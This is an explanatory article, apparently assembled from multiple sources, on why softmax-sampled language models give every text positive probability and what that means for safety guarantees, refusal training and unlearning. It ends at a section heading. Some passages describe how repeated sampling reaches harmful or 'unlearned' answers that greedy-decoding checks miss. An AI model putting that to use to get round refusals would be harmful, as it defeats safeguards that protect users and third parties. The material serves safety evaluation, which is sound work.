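# Positive probability of every output in sampled language models, and what it means for safety guarantees

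## How a language model turns scores into text

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, usually picking each piece at random according to probabilities that it recomputes at every step. The positive-probability argument is that the softmax, the function that produces these probabilities, gives every possible text a chance above zero, including harmful texts. Because people use these programs billions of times a day, on this argument, harm must eventually occur, and nobody can guarantee that it won't.

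*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) opens with a version of this argument and concludes that "even rare unsafe behaviors will inevitably occur" at the present scale of use. The premise about scale is the easiest to check. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, when the service had some 700 million users. A year later its maker, OpenAI, reported more than a billion (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Google's models process nearly 32 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute for software that calls them directly (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

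Angell and colleagues calculate that if a model answers a million queries a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will give one harmful answer a day on average. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer on a given day is about 63%, because some days have two or three and others have none.

The premise about the softmax and the conclusion about guarantees are harder to assess, and both depend on definitions.

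### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and in many schemes it averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of somewhere between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand tokens.

At each step, the model takes in the text so far, meaning the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already written, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. As described in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), the network compresses the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers, and each token has its own list of the same length. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A logit can be any real number. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities,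 since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The softmax turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total. With a temperature T, which divides the logits first, the probability of token v is

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

where z_v is the logit of v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a real number is always positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) uses the word "dense" for a distribution of this kind.

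The temperature T controls how much more likely high-scoring tokens are than the rest. The ratio of token a's probability to token b's is exp((z_a − z_b) / T), so lowering T widens the gap between them. As T grows without limit, all tokens approach equal probability. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top token, but every token has a positive probability at any T above zero.

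### From probabilities to a text

The network produces a list of probabilities, and a separate decoding rule picks the token. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the decision rule for extracting text from a model. The same model can produce quite different texts under different rules. In Aboulalaâ's two-stage description, the rule may first alter the probabilities, and then it draws a token. The draw is like throwing a dart at random at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The token whose piece the dart hits comes next.

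Plain sampling leaves the probabilities alone and throws the dart. Three other rules recur in what follows:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains so that it sums to one.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 to 0.95.
- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and throws no dart.

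Engineers adopted top-k and nucleus sampling to improve the quality of generated text. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, plain sampling is almost certain to pick at least one of them, and the model has to continue from what it has written. An implausible token is not necessarily harmful, but both rules give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, which matters for the argument that every output has positive probability.

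The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

P(y₁ … y_n | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_n | x, y₁ … y_{n−1})

Here x is the prompt and the y's are the tokens of the answer. The vocabulary includes an end-of-text token, and the answer stops when the rule picks it. Meister and colleagues point out that without such a token, the probabilities of all finite texts could not sum to one. Even with it, some probability can go to texts that never end. In their example, the chance of stopping is 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, and about 58% of runs never stop. Deployed systems cap the length of answers, so every answer is finite.

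### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a stranger's home address. The vocabulary has three tokens, "no", "yes" and the end-of-text token, and the system stops after at most two steps. The temperature is 1, and the logits are as follows.

| Text so far | Logits: no, yes, end | Probabilities: no, yes, end |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 5, 1, 0 | 0.9756, 0.0179, 0.0066 |
| no | 1, 0, 4 | 0.0466, 0.0171, 0.9362 |
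| yes | 0, 1, 2 | 0.0900, 0.2447, 0.6652 |

For the first row, exp(5) is 148.41, exp(1) is 2.72 and exp(0) is 1. These add up to 152.13, so the probability of "yes" is 2.72 / 152.13, or 0.0179. The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.9756, the first token is "no". If it is between 0.9756 and 0.9934, the first token is "yes". If it is higher, the first token is the end token and the answer is empty.

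Multiplying along each path gives all the texts that this system can produce:

| Text | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| no | 0.9756 × 0.9362 | 0.9134 |
| no no | 0.9756 × 0.0466 | 0.0455 |
| no yes | 0.9756 × 0.0171 | 0.0167 |
| yes | 0.0179 × 0.6652 | 0.0119 |
| (empty) | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| yes yes | 0.0179 × 0.2447 | 0.0044 |
| yes no | 0.0179 × 0.0900 | 0.0016 |

The seven probabilities sum to one, apart from rounding. Halving the temperature doubles every logit and lowers the chance that the answer starts with "yes" from 1.8% to about 0.03%. Doubling the temperature instead raises that chance to 11%. Greedy decoding gives the plain "no" every time.

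### The harmful set and its judge

The support is the set of outputs with probability above zero. In the example, it contains all seven texts under plain sampling but only one under greedy decoding. The support therefore depends on the decoding rule as well as the model and the prompt, so the claim that a model can produce a given text is incomplete without the decoding rule.

The harmful set is the set of outputs to a given prompt that a stated judge counts as harmful. The harm probability is the chance that one sampled answer falls in it, which is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

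h(x) = Σ P(y | x), over all texts y that the judge counts as harmful

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity this way for texts up to a fixed length. Angell and colleagues use the same idea and call it "query-risk".

The harm probability depends on the judge as well as the model. A word list that flags any answer containing "yes" catches four of the seven texts, which gives a harm probability of 0.035. A person reading the same answers might decide that "no yes" is muddled and "yes no" is a retraction, and count only "yes" and "yes yes" as harmful. That gives a harm probability of 0.016 for the same model.

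People who run real evaluations also have to choose how to judge which outputs are harmful. Kapoor and colleagues' software accepts fixed rules about words or structure, trained classifiers, or a second language model that judges meaning. Angell and colleagues use a trained classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would include all the same answers and possibly more. Any claim about the probability of harm, including the claim that it is positive, therefore depends on the judge used, and a judge can label harmless answers as harmful or miss harmful ones.

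The sum matters because any single long text is improbable. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of less than one in a billion. A harmful answer may have an enormous number of possible wordings that are fairly likely as a group, even though each has a negligible probability. Looking at one answer does not reveal the probability of the group. Kapoor and colleagues give an example of a prompt for which greedy decoding produces a refusal, while the branches it does not follow have a harm probability of 0.28.

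No one can compute the sum directly for a real model, because with 50,000 tokens and 100 steps there are about 10^470 possible texts. Kapoor and colleagues keep only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a maximum number, and count the rest as unknown. The unknown part grows quickly. A procedure that keeps 99% of the probability at every step may have only 37% left after 100 steps. Their result is therefore a lower bound on the harm probability, and the true value may be much higher.

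### Three promises

"This model is safe" can mean at least three things in terms of h(x). In each, a permitted prompt is any input the system accepts, and ε is a small number that whoever makes the promise must state.

| Promise | Formula |
|---|---|
| Zero-probability guarantee | h(x) = 0 for every permitted prompt x |
| Bound for each use | h(x) ≤ ε for every permitted prompt x |
| Low average | the mean of h(x) over typical prompts is at most ε |

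The positive-probability argument is an objection to the zero-probability guarantee. The guarantee is false if the softmax gives even one harmful text a positive probability, however small, for even one permitted prompt.

A bound ε on the probability of harm in each use is a different kind of claim, and a positive h(x) does not refute it. Engineers who verify other random systems routinely make such claims, and Kapoor and colleagues borrow their notation, in which P≤0.01 [F harm] means that the probability of ever reaching a harmful state is at most 1%. How much protection a bound gives depends on ε and on the amount of use. At 2.6 billion messages a day, with one answer to each and an ε of one in a billion, the bound allows an average of up to 2.6 harmful answers a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the harm is, which the formula does not take into account.

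The low average is much weaker, because it depends on which prompts count as typical and how often each appears. The average can be one in a million even if one prompt produces harm every time, as long as that prompt makes up no more than a millionth of the traffic. Someone who wants the harmful answer will send that prompt. Users can also leave the typical range without hostile intent. Angell and colleagues found that simply rewording a query could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is poor evidence about similar wordings.

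Another confusing phrase is "almost surely", which means "with probability exactly one" in probability theory but sounds like a bound with a small ε in ordinary speech. A model that is almost surely safe on every permitted prompt therefore meets the zero-probability guarantee.

The "almost" in "almost surely" is needed for infinite cases. If a fair coin is tossed forever, heads every time is a possible outcome, but its probability is zero, so tails almost surely turns up without being guaranteed to. This distinction disappears for finite texts. They can all be listed, first the texts of one token, then those of two, and so on, so the probability of any set of them is the sum of the probabilities of its members. A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every one of them is zero. So if a model's answer to a prompt is almost surely harmless, every harmful text has probability zero and lies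 outside the support. A model that gives a harmless answer with probability 0.999999999 does not meet this condition.

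## Why softmax gives every text a positive probability

Every logit is a finite number, so its exponential is positive. The softmax divides that exponential by a positive, finite sum, so every token has a probability above zero. The probability of a finite answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. Most vocabularies include every byte, which lets a sampler produce any text, even one made of nonsense words.

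The proof fails if a logit is minus infinity, because its exponential is then zero. A network with finite weights doesn't normally produce such a logit, but other software can insert one. For example, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, implements top-k and nucleus sampling by setting the logits of excluded tokens to minus infinity before applying the softmax.

### The floor under each token

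Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens, the highest and lowest logits differ by at most R, and the temperature is 1. Then z_v is at least z_max − R, and no term in the sum exceeds exp(z_max), so

p(v) ≥ exp(z_max − R) / (V × exp(z_max)) = exp(−R) / V

In the earlier example of the stranger's address, the first logits were 5, 1 and 0. R is 5 and V is 3, so the floor is 0.0022. The least likely token had a probability of 0.0066, which is above the floor.

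With R = 30 and V = 100,000, which is closer to a real model, the floor is about 9 in 10^19. A token has a probability this low only if nearly all the others tie for the highest logit. If one token has the highest logit and all the rest are 30 below it, each of the rest has a probability of about 9 in 10^14, a hundred thousand times the floor.

If every token in a 50-token text has the floor probability, the text has a probability of about 10^-901. At 2.6 billion answers a day, it would take about 10^892 days on average to appear. Harmful answers written in ordinary sentences are far more probable than this, so the floor proves only that their probability isn't zero and is a poor guide to how often harm occurs.

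The same R can hold for every prompt. The model computes a logit by multiplying two lists of numbers, one for the token and one for the text so far. The token's list is fixed after training, and most current models rescale the text's list before multiplying, which limits its size. In these models, the gap between two logits therefore has a maximum across all prompts, and every token's probability is at least exp(−R)/V whatever the prompt. Having one bound for all prompts matters for claims about what happens in the long run.

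Temperature divides the logits, so it also divides R, and the floor becomes exp(−R/T)/V. With the same R and V:

| Temperature | Floor for one token | 50 tokens at the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10^-12 | 10^-576 |
| 1 | 9 × 10^-19 | 10^-901 |
| 0.5 | 9 × 10^-32 | 10^-1553 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10^-136 | 10^-6764 |

As the temperature rises, the floor approaches 1/V.

### Why training avoids zeros

One reason developers use softmax, rather than a function that gives some tokens a probability of zero, is that they train models to reduce the log loss. This is −log p for each token of the training text, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 13.8 when p is one in a million, and infinite when p is zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) points out that zeros cause the same problem in evaluation. If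 a model gives zero probability to a word that then appears, its perplexity, a standard score for how well it predicts new text, is infinite.

The problem is older than neural networks. An n-gram model estimates probabilities by counting how often each word follows each short phrase in the training text. Most of these counts are zero, so engineers have long "smoothed" the models by giving every word a little probability. Hewitt and colleagues generated text from a 5-gram model, which looks back four words, after smoothing it with a uniform distribution. The text turned to nonsense as soon as the sampler drew a word whose count was zero, because the phrase the model then had to continue had never appeared in the training text.

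They suggest that neural language models do something similar without anyone adding the smoothing by hand. To assign zero probability safely, a model would have to learn exactly which words can never follow a given text, which is very difficult. It can instead leave some probability on every word. Models often train on each piece of text only once, so each training step uses new text, and spreading probability this way lowers the loss.

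In their idealised version, the model's distribution is a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one, and truncated sampling is meant to remove the nearly uniform part. If that part has at most a fifth of the weight and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, an impossible word gets a probability of at most about four in a million. Real models spread this probability much less evenly. The mixture also explains why models give probability to nonsense better than it explains why they give it to harmful text, since people do write harmful text and models learn from it.

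Log loss strongly discourages a model from assigning a token zero probability, but barely discourages tiny probabilities. If one token in a million-token text has a probability of 10^-100, it adds 230 to the total loss, or 0.00023 per token. If that token has a probability of zero, the average loss is infinite. The objective therefore allows a model to make a text extremely improbable, as long as its probability stays above zero.

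### The entropy term and sparsemax

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, explain the positive probabilities in another way. They treat each step of decoding as a choice of a probability distribution q over the next token. The softmax is the distribution that maximises

Σ q(v) z_v − λ Σ q(v) log q(v)

The first sum is the average logit, and maximizing it alone would put all the probability on the top token. The second part is λ times the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. The number λ is the temperature, and setting it to zero removes the entropy term and leaves greedy decoding.

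The slope of q log q is 1 + log q, which goes to minus infinity as q approaches zero, so giving an excluded token a small enough probability always raises the entropy term by more than it lowers the average logit. Suppose λ is 1 and a token's logit is 30 below the top one. Moving a small amount ε of probability to it from the top token lowers the average logit by 30ε but raises the entropy by roughly ε log(1/ε), which is larger if ε is small enough. Moving more probability keeps increasing the sum of average logit and entropy until the token has exp(−30) times the top token's probability, which is the ratio in the softmax formula. A bigger gap makes the optimal probability smaller, but never zero.

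Sparsemax replaces the entropy with a penalty of (λ/2) Σ q(v)². The slope of this penalty at zero is zero, so a token with a low enough logit gains nothing from being included. Ji and colleagues derive the solution

q(v) = max(0, z_v − η) / λ

where η is the threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. To find it, the software sorts the logits, guesses that the top k tokens survive, computes the threshold for that guess, and checks that it falls between token k and token k + 1.

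For the first step of the address example, with logits of 5, 1 and 0, the two functions give the following probabilities.

| Function | no | yes | end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Sparsemax, λ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, λ = 5 | 0.550 | 0.247 | 0.202 |
| Sparsemax, λ = 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Any token whose logit is at least λ below the highest logit gets a probability of exactly zero. With λ = 1, the assistant in the example never starts its answer with "yes". Positive probability for every text is therefore a property of the softmax, not of language models in general.

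A zero probability from sparsemax is still a weak basis for safety, because it depends on the logits, which depend on the prompt. If another wording of the request gave "no" a logit of 5 and "yes" a logit of 4.5, sparsemax with λ = 1 would give "yes" a probability of 0.25. Developers also need a different loss to train with sparsemax, because the training text will sooner or later contain a token to which the model has given zero probability, which makes the usual log loss infinite.

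### Rounding on real computers

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. vLLM computes the softmax in 32-bit floating point, in which the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10^-45. Anything much smaller becomes zero (underflow). Softmax code usually subtracts the top logit from all the others first, so a token's probability underflows if its logit is more than about 104 below the top one after division by the temperature. A token whose logit is 30 below the top has a positive probability at a temperature of 1, but at 0.25 the gap becomes 120 and the probability is exactly zero.

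Underflow doesn't affect the probability of a whole text in the same way. 10^-901 is also too small to store in a standard 64-bit floating-point number, but the sampler never has to store it, because it draws one token at a time and doesn't multiply the probabilities together.

The random numbers have a bigger effect. On GPUs, the chips that run most language models, the software often picks a token by drawing a random number E_v for each token v from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, then choosing the token with the largest p(v)/E_v. In exact arithmetic, this chooses each token with probability p(v). For a rare token to be chosen, its E_v generally has to be extremely small, and 32-bit random numbers may not include values that small.

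A vLLM contributor measured this on an Nvidia H100 chip (tianyu-z, *Fix FP64 Gumbel precision coverage*, 2026). The shortest of 200 million 32-bit waiting times was exactly 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8. Eight of 200 million 64-bit times were shorter than that. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a billion and the top token has nearly all the rest. Even with the shortest possible 32-bit time, the rare token wins only if the top token draws a time of about 60 or more, which has a probability of around 10^-26.

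tianyu-z then ran 100,000 races between one top token and 262,144 others, each with a logit 20.5 below it. The others together had about 0.03% of the probability and should have won about 33 times. They won 32 times with 64-bit noise and never with 32-bit noise. The change that came with these tests, which the project accepted in June 2026, extends an existing 64-bit option to more of vLLM's samplers, but 32-bit noise is still the default.

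Other software has similar limits. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical library, its default 32-bit sampling is biased for probabilities below about 10^-7. A more precise mode lowers this threshold to about 10^-14 but roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling.

How much this matters depends on the kind of model. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng et al., 2024) studies models that start with a fully masked text and fill it in over many steps. Their samplers use Gumbel noise, a mathematically equivalent form of the race, and this noise can't exceed about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic or about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. Switching from 32 to 64 bits raised the entropy of the generated text from 5.17 to 5.66. Cutting off the 64-bit noise at the 32-bit limit lowered the entropy to 5.12, which shows that the limit caused the lower entropy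 in 32-bit sampling.

They also proved that cutting off the noise increases the ratio of any larger probability to any smaller one, much as a lower temperature does. But they found no notable problem in models that generate one token at a time. tianyu-z likewise calls the effect "usually tiny" for these models.

*GRAFT* (2026), a paper on another kind of diffusion language model, directly tests the 32-bit sampler in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. Over 400,000 draws from an artificial distribution, the low-probability tokens together came up 0.993 times as often as they should have, with an uncertainty of 0.011. This is compatible with the vLLM result. 400,000 draws are enough to show that the combined frequency of these tokens is about right, but too few to detect the loss of tokens with probabilities near one in a billion.

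Such a loss could still matter at scale. If 2.6 billion answers a day each had a one-in-a-billion chance of starting with a particular token, sampling with exact arithmetic would produce about 2.6 such answers a day, while the 32-bit race would in practice produce none.

Rounding can also make a rare token more likely. Some samplers use the dart described earlier, a single random number between 0 and 1. If that number can take only 2^24 evenly spaced values, a piece of the line a billionth wide contains either one of these values or none, depending on where it falls. The sampler therefore picks that piece's token with a probability of either about 60 in a billion or zero.

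The random numbers come from a deterministic program that starts from a seed, which further limits the possible outputs. A participant in *Bug in torch.multinomial*, a discussion on PyTorch's forum, noted that one random-number routine appears to take only a 32-bit seed. If a system started each answer from a fresh seed of that size and kept everything else the same, a given prompt could have at most 4.3 billion different answers. The softmax gives a positive probability to about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, so nearly all of them would be impossible to produce. But an event with a probability of one in a million would still occur for roughly 4,300 of the seeds.

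### Samplers that return impossible tokens

Software faults have also produced the opposite error, where a sampler returns an option whose probability is exactly zero. In *Bad behavior of `.multinomial()` function?*, another discussion on the PyTorch forum, a user set the logits of forbidden options to minus infinity but still found them in the results at a rate of 0.00043. A second person could not reproduce this, but a third checked that the forbidden probabilities were zero and reproduced the fault on two machines.

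A later fault of this kind came from the way the sampler added up probabilities. It kept a running total over the options, drew a random number and picked the option at which the total passed that number. An option with zero probability should leave the total unchanged, so it should never be picked. But a GPU computes many parts of the total at once, and rounding can make the total dip slightly and rise again. If the rise falls on an option with zero probability, the sampler can pick that option. PyTorch's *multinomial: fix detection of zero probability* changed the code to check each option's own probability instead of relying on the total. A later correction, *Fix multinomial CUDA misalignment and non-deterministic behavior*, notes that the total may still dip even in 32-bit arithmetic.

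The race avoids this fault. A token with p(v) = 0 scores zero for any nonzero waiting time, and according to PyTorch's documentation, *torch.Tensor.exponential_* never returns zero. So although this method loses some very rare tokens, it reliably avoids tokens that a filter has excluded.

Deployed models have had sampling faults as well. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an error that put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It affected two Opus models for four days in August 2025 and Sonnet 4 for just over a week. InfoQ (2025) attributes the error to a misconfigured server and also reports that a compiler bug in an approximate form of top-k selection affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters. Neither fault was about harmful content, but a proof that a decoding rule excludes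 a token covers only the rule, and faulty software could still output that token.

### Whether rounding makes a model safer

On a real computer, not every text has a positive probability. Some texts contain a token whose probability underflows to zero or that the sampler can't select, so the system will never produce them. The positive-probability argument still holds, because it requires only that one harmful text remain possible.

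Rounding would rule out all harmful texts only if, for every permitted prompt, each of them contained at least one token with a probability below the cutoff. There is no reason to expect that. The cutoff applies to single tokens, so a text can be very improbable even if none of its tokens falls below it. Suppose a harmful answer starts with a token of probability one in a million and continues with 49 tokens of probability 0.5. The text has a probability of about 2 in 10^21, but the probability of every token is well above the 32-bit limit.

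The cutoff is also unrelated to meaning, so it can remove a rare surname, an unusual but correct word, or a rare refusal as easily as the start of a harmful answer. A token below the cutoff after one prompt may be well above it after another. An engineer who switches to 64-bit noise for better accuracy would bring back many of the lost tokens without changing the model.

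## Whether safety training can bring a probability to zero

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. This training leaves the softmax in place, so every text keeps a positive probability. Training can only change how small that probability is, and one common method has an exact formula for its ideal result.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring function gives each answer a number called a reward, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model that predicts people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the new model stays fluent and doesn't exploit flaws in the scoring.

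### The optimum with a KL penalty

Fix a prompt, and let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of text y and q(y) the new model's. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise:

KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p₀(y))

With a reward r(y) and a positive number β that sets the strength of the penalty, the aim is to maximise

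J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q ‖ p₀)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof line by line. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log[ q(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The values p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't generally sum to one. If Z is their total, dividing by Z gives a probability distribution:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into J gives

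J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p\*)

β log Z doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p\*. The optimum is therefore p\*, which is found by multiplying each text's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If p₀ were uniform, this would be the softmax again, with rewards as the logits and β as the temperature.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and finds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and colleagues, 2022) treats p₀ as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as evidence. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in 2023 to derive direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward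 model.

The exponential of a finite number is positive, so p\*(y) is zero only where p₀(y) was already zero. Giving any other output zero probability would require a reward of minus infinity or a β of zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls training "support-preserving" if every output that was possible beforehand remains possible.

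### What a reward gap of 2 does

Suppose harmless answers get a reward of 1, harmful answers get −1, and β is 0.1. The optimum multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(−2/0.1) = exp(−20), or about 2 billionths. If the starting model gives out the stranger's address 20% of the time, the optimal model does so about once in 2 billion answers.

| β | Factor on the odds | Harm probability, starting from 20% |
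|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.46% |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-10 |
| 0.05 | 4 × 10^-18 | 1 × 10^-18 |

These numbers assume that the scoring function scores every harmful answer correctly. Suppose it scores some of them as harmless, and that these made up a thousandth of the original probability of harm. They started with a total probability of 0.0002 and get the same reward as the harmless answers, so at the optimum their total probability is 0.00025. With β = 0.1, this is nearly half a million times the harm probability in the table, and lowering β would not reduce the 0.00025. Errors in the reward can therefore matter far more than the fact that the exponential never reaches zero.

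### How real training departs from the formula

The formula also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the identity for J to compare training methods, because a higher J, the average reward after the penalty, means a smaller KL divergence from the optimum. But J is insensitive to rare texts. If a model's harm probability is one in a million and the optimum's is one in 2 billion, the model gives harmful answers about 2,000 times as often as the optimum would. With β = 0.1, this lowers J by less than a millionth of a point.

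The software also learns from sampled answers. If it draws 16 answers to a prompt with a harm probability of one in a million, there is about a 1 in 60,000 chance that any of them is harmful. Without a harmful example, training gets little signal to make harmful answers less likely. Stopping early will therefore usually leave rare harmful answers more likely than they are at the optimum. Stopping early also can't bring their probability to zero, because a finite number of finite updates leaves the weights finite.

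Some developers drop the penalty. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), for example, writes the objective as the average reward alone. The optimum then gives probability zero to every answer with less than the highest reward, but a softmax can approach this only as the gaps between logits grow without limit. Progress also slows as harmful answers become less likely. In the simplest case, with one harmless and one harmful answer and plain gradient ascent on their logits, each update is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability of the harmful answer. Once h is small, it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps, so halving it takes about as many further steps as the training has already used.

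The formula applies to each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts. Training can make a refusal nearly certain on the prompts it includes but have less effect on others.

### Whether reinforcement learning stays within the base model's support

Researchers have studied this question mostly by asking whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that the base model it started from could not. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the optimum has the same form whether the reward comes from human preferences or from automatic checks, so results on maths and puzzles are relevant to safety training.

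Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measure "empirical support", the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of tries, often thousands. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model given long reinforcement training, and its base model both solved 2,388 of 3,404 questions. The trained model alone solved another 48, and the base model alone solved another 175.

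The trained models were much more reliable on a single attempt. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, a ProRL model got 96% right on the first attempt and its base model got 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting legs, the ProRL model got 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model got 30% and the base model 40%.

The KL formula can't explain that reversal. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, which is at least 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the trained model would then do at least as well as the base model, on average, for any number of attempts. Luck in sampling may account for some of the 175 lost questions, but the leg-counting result suggests that real training made some right answers less likely.

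A lost question still has a positive success probability. If a model fails in all of 8,192 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on that probability is about 1 in 2,700. If a safety test sampled 8,192 answers to one prompt and found none harmful, the same bound would apply to the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, and *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites work on both sides. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without exploration from outside, training mainly reweights answers that the model already samples. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but as training continued, other problems became unsolvable, which increasingly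 offset the gain.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both views. The probabilities of the steps in a long solution multiply, so a model that gets each of 30 steps right 80% of the time completes the whole solution about once in 800 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in five attempts. The solution was already possible at 80%, but too rare to see. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful task with many steps, so training a model on harmless tasks that share those steps could make it much more likely to complete the harmful one.

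Training may also mainly affect how an answer begins. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared the probabilities of 1,530 pairs of valid arithmetic solutions early and late in training. Probability fell most at the first number, which determines the type of solution, but the model could still finish a solution. If refusal training works similarly, a harmful answer is improbable mainly because its first few tokens are improbable.

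### A model that never learned the fact

The hardest case for the positive-probability argument is a model that doesn't know the dangerous fact. It could still state the fact by chance. Drawing tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 produces a given 10-token sentence with a probability of 10^-50. That probability is positive but far too small to matter, since at 2.6 billion answers a day the sentence would take about 4 × 10^40 days to appear on average.

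A language model guesses better than random typing, but a correct guess isn't necessarily useful. Suppose people ask a model for a four-digit door code it has never seen, and it picks codes at random. It gives the right one once in 10,000 answers, but nobody learns the code this way, because every wrong code comes up just as often. Someone who could try them all at the door wouldn't need the model. The risk of revealing a dangerous fact therefore depends on whether the model gives the right answer noticeably more often than the wrong ones. An insult or a threat, however, can do harm each time it appears.

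In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give correct answers that were not in their training data. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and compared a model trained on the answers with one trained without them. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which try to remove facts from a model after training. An automatic judge decided whether each sampled answer contained the correct fact.

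| Model | Correct in one sample | Correct at least once in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 29% | 89% |
| Never trained on the facts | 17% | 62% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 21% | 75% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 4% |

The model that never saw the facts scored 17%, because some answers are easy to guess and the judge may accept some wrong ones. A fair test of forgetting therefore compares an unlearned model with this baseline, not with zero. NPO, a common method, scores slightly above the baseline. RULE-GradDiff, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, samples answers during training and trains against those that reveal the fact. It scores 4% over 128 samples, which is above zero but well below the baseline, so it seems to suppress even lucky guesses.

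Tests that use only greedy decoding can miss information that a model still reveals when sampled. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) had already found that a model could seem to have forgotten the Harry Potter books when judged on single answers, but still give correct answers when sampled. Reisizadeh and colleagues show one reason. In their example, unlearning made the first token of the sensitive answer unlikely, but once the sampler drew that token, the model assigned high probability to the rest of the answer.

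### How far filtering and unlearning lower the probability

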